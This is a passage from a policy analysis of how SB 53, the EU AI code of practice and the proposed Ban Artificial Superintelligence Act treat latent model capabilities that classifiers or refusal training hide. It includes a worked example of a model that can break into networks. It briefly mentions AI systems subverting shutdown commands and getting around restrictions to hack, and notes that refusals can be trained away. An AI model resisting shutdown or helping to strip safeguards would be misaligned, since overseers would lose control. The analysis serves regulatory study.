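The code is looser about security. A company doesn't have to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. That comparison also uses a single version of each model, but the code doesn't specify which one. A company could try to compare a version that refuses dangerous requests with an open model that doesn't. But companies are supposed to interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of reducing risk, which should rule this out.

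The code differs most from SB 53 in how it treats changes after release. Under the code, a company must update its report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If the company caused this by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. A change like Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology classifiers would probably require an updated report in advance, even if the weights stayed the same. For its most capable models, a company must generally send an update at least every six months, whether or not such a change occurs.

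The original developer also has to plan for other people modifying the model. It must treat the ease of removing the model's guardrails as a source of risk, choose mitigations that suit how it releases the model, and give people who modify the model a way to report serious incidents. The chapter doesn't specify when someone who retrains a model takes over the developer's duties.

Another weakness is that a company might never have to write the full report for a model it keeps for its own research, because the report is due only when a model goes on the market. Lighter tests during development and the rule about acceptable risk still apply to that model. When the company does put a model on the market, the report must describe how it has used that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

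### Whether the proposed federal ban covers latent ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and has not become law.

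The permanent ban covers AI that exceeds human ability across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A broader ban on "precursor" traits is more relevant to current models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, inside or outside a company.

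The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. "Capacity" suggests latent ability, since a model has the capacity to do something even when a filter stops it. The ban on possession supports the same reading, because a company that sells a filtered product still possesses the unfiltered weights. A helpful-only model built for a safety test could also be illegal to own.

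Reason reads the bill this way and objects that it bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It argues that the ban would cover models already in use, because the sponsors said that today's AI can automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which the bill lists as traits. Whether current models "greatly accelerate" research is debatable, but the bill does not similarly qualify "automate".

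The sponsors also describe abilities, but they consider banning them the purpose of the bill. In a press release reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. Both sides therefore seem to agree that the traits refer to abilities, but disagree about whether a law should forbid those abilities.

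One part of the sponsors' summary fits a behavioral reading better. The new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". These phrases partly describe what a model does, and refusal training might stop a model from doing these things without removing the underlying skill. If the department accepted that as removal, a developer could keep a model that still had the skill, which is hard to defend given the ban on possession.

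*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September outline by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" would cover an open-weight model that had such abilities but refused to use them, since anyone could train the refusals away. The summary that the sponsors released with the bill later that month leaves that phrase out.

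Under the bill, as is usual with bans on training, a company may discover only through testing that it has already broken the law. Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so avoiding the tests wouldn't necessarily protect a company. A workable version would probably need to give developers time to report what they found and secure or delete the model without penalty.

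Casar has said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In November he called for a narrower bill on that subject in the next Congress. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so the narrower bill would have to specify whether the term means a model's ability to do the research or a company's use of the model to do it.

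### One model under all four texts

Suppose a large developer trains a model, X, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Without classifiers, X breaks into a well-defended network on its own in 60% of attempts. With classifiers, expert attackers spend a month trying to get X to do this and never succeed.

| Text | Sale with classifiers | Staff use without classifiers | Publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
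| SB 53 | Allowed if the company follows its framework and publishes a report | Allowed if the framework permits it; the state gets a summary of any risk assessment | Counts as deployment; allowed if the framework permits it |
| EU code | Allowed if the company finds the risk acceptable after testing both versions | Allowed if the company finds the risk acceptable | Allowed only if the risk is acceptable once anyone can run X without classifiers |
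| Proposed federal ban | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |

New York's law will probably treat a sale or publication of the weights much as California's does from January.

In California, the answer depends heavily on how the company's own framework defines the threshold. If the threshold is based on what X can do without mitigations, X exceeds it and the company has to apply whatever safeguards it promised. If it is based on what customers can get X to do, X falls below it and the company may not have to do anything more. SB 53 seems to permit either wording, although a court could decide that a model's "capabilities" include what it can do with the filters off. A company that had signed the EU code couldn't rely on the second wording alone, because the code requires it to base its tiers on capabilities and to include the unprotected version in its assessment.

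Six months after launch, the developer loosens the classifiers because they block too much ordinary security work. Expert attackers can now get X to break into the network in 10% of attempts. In California, the company has to publish a new transparency report only if it considers X substantially modified under its own criteria, although its framework may require more. Under the EU code, it would almost certainly have to reassess the risk before making the change, since its case for selling X depended on the old classifiers. The federal ban would treat X as before, because the model already had the forbidden ability.
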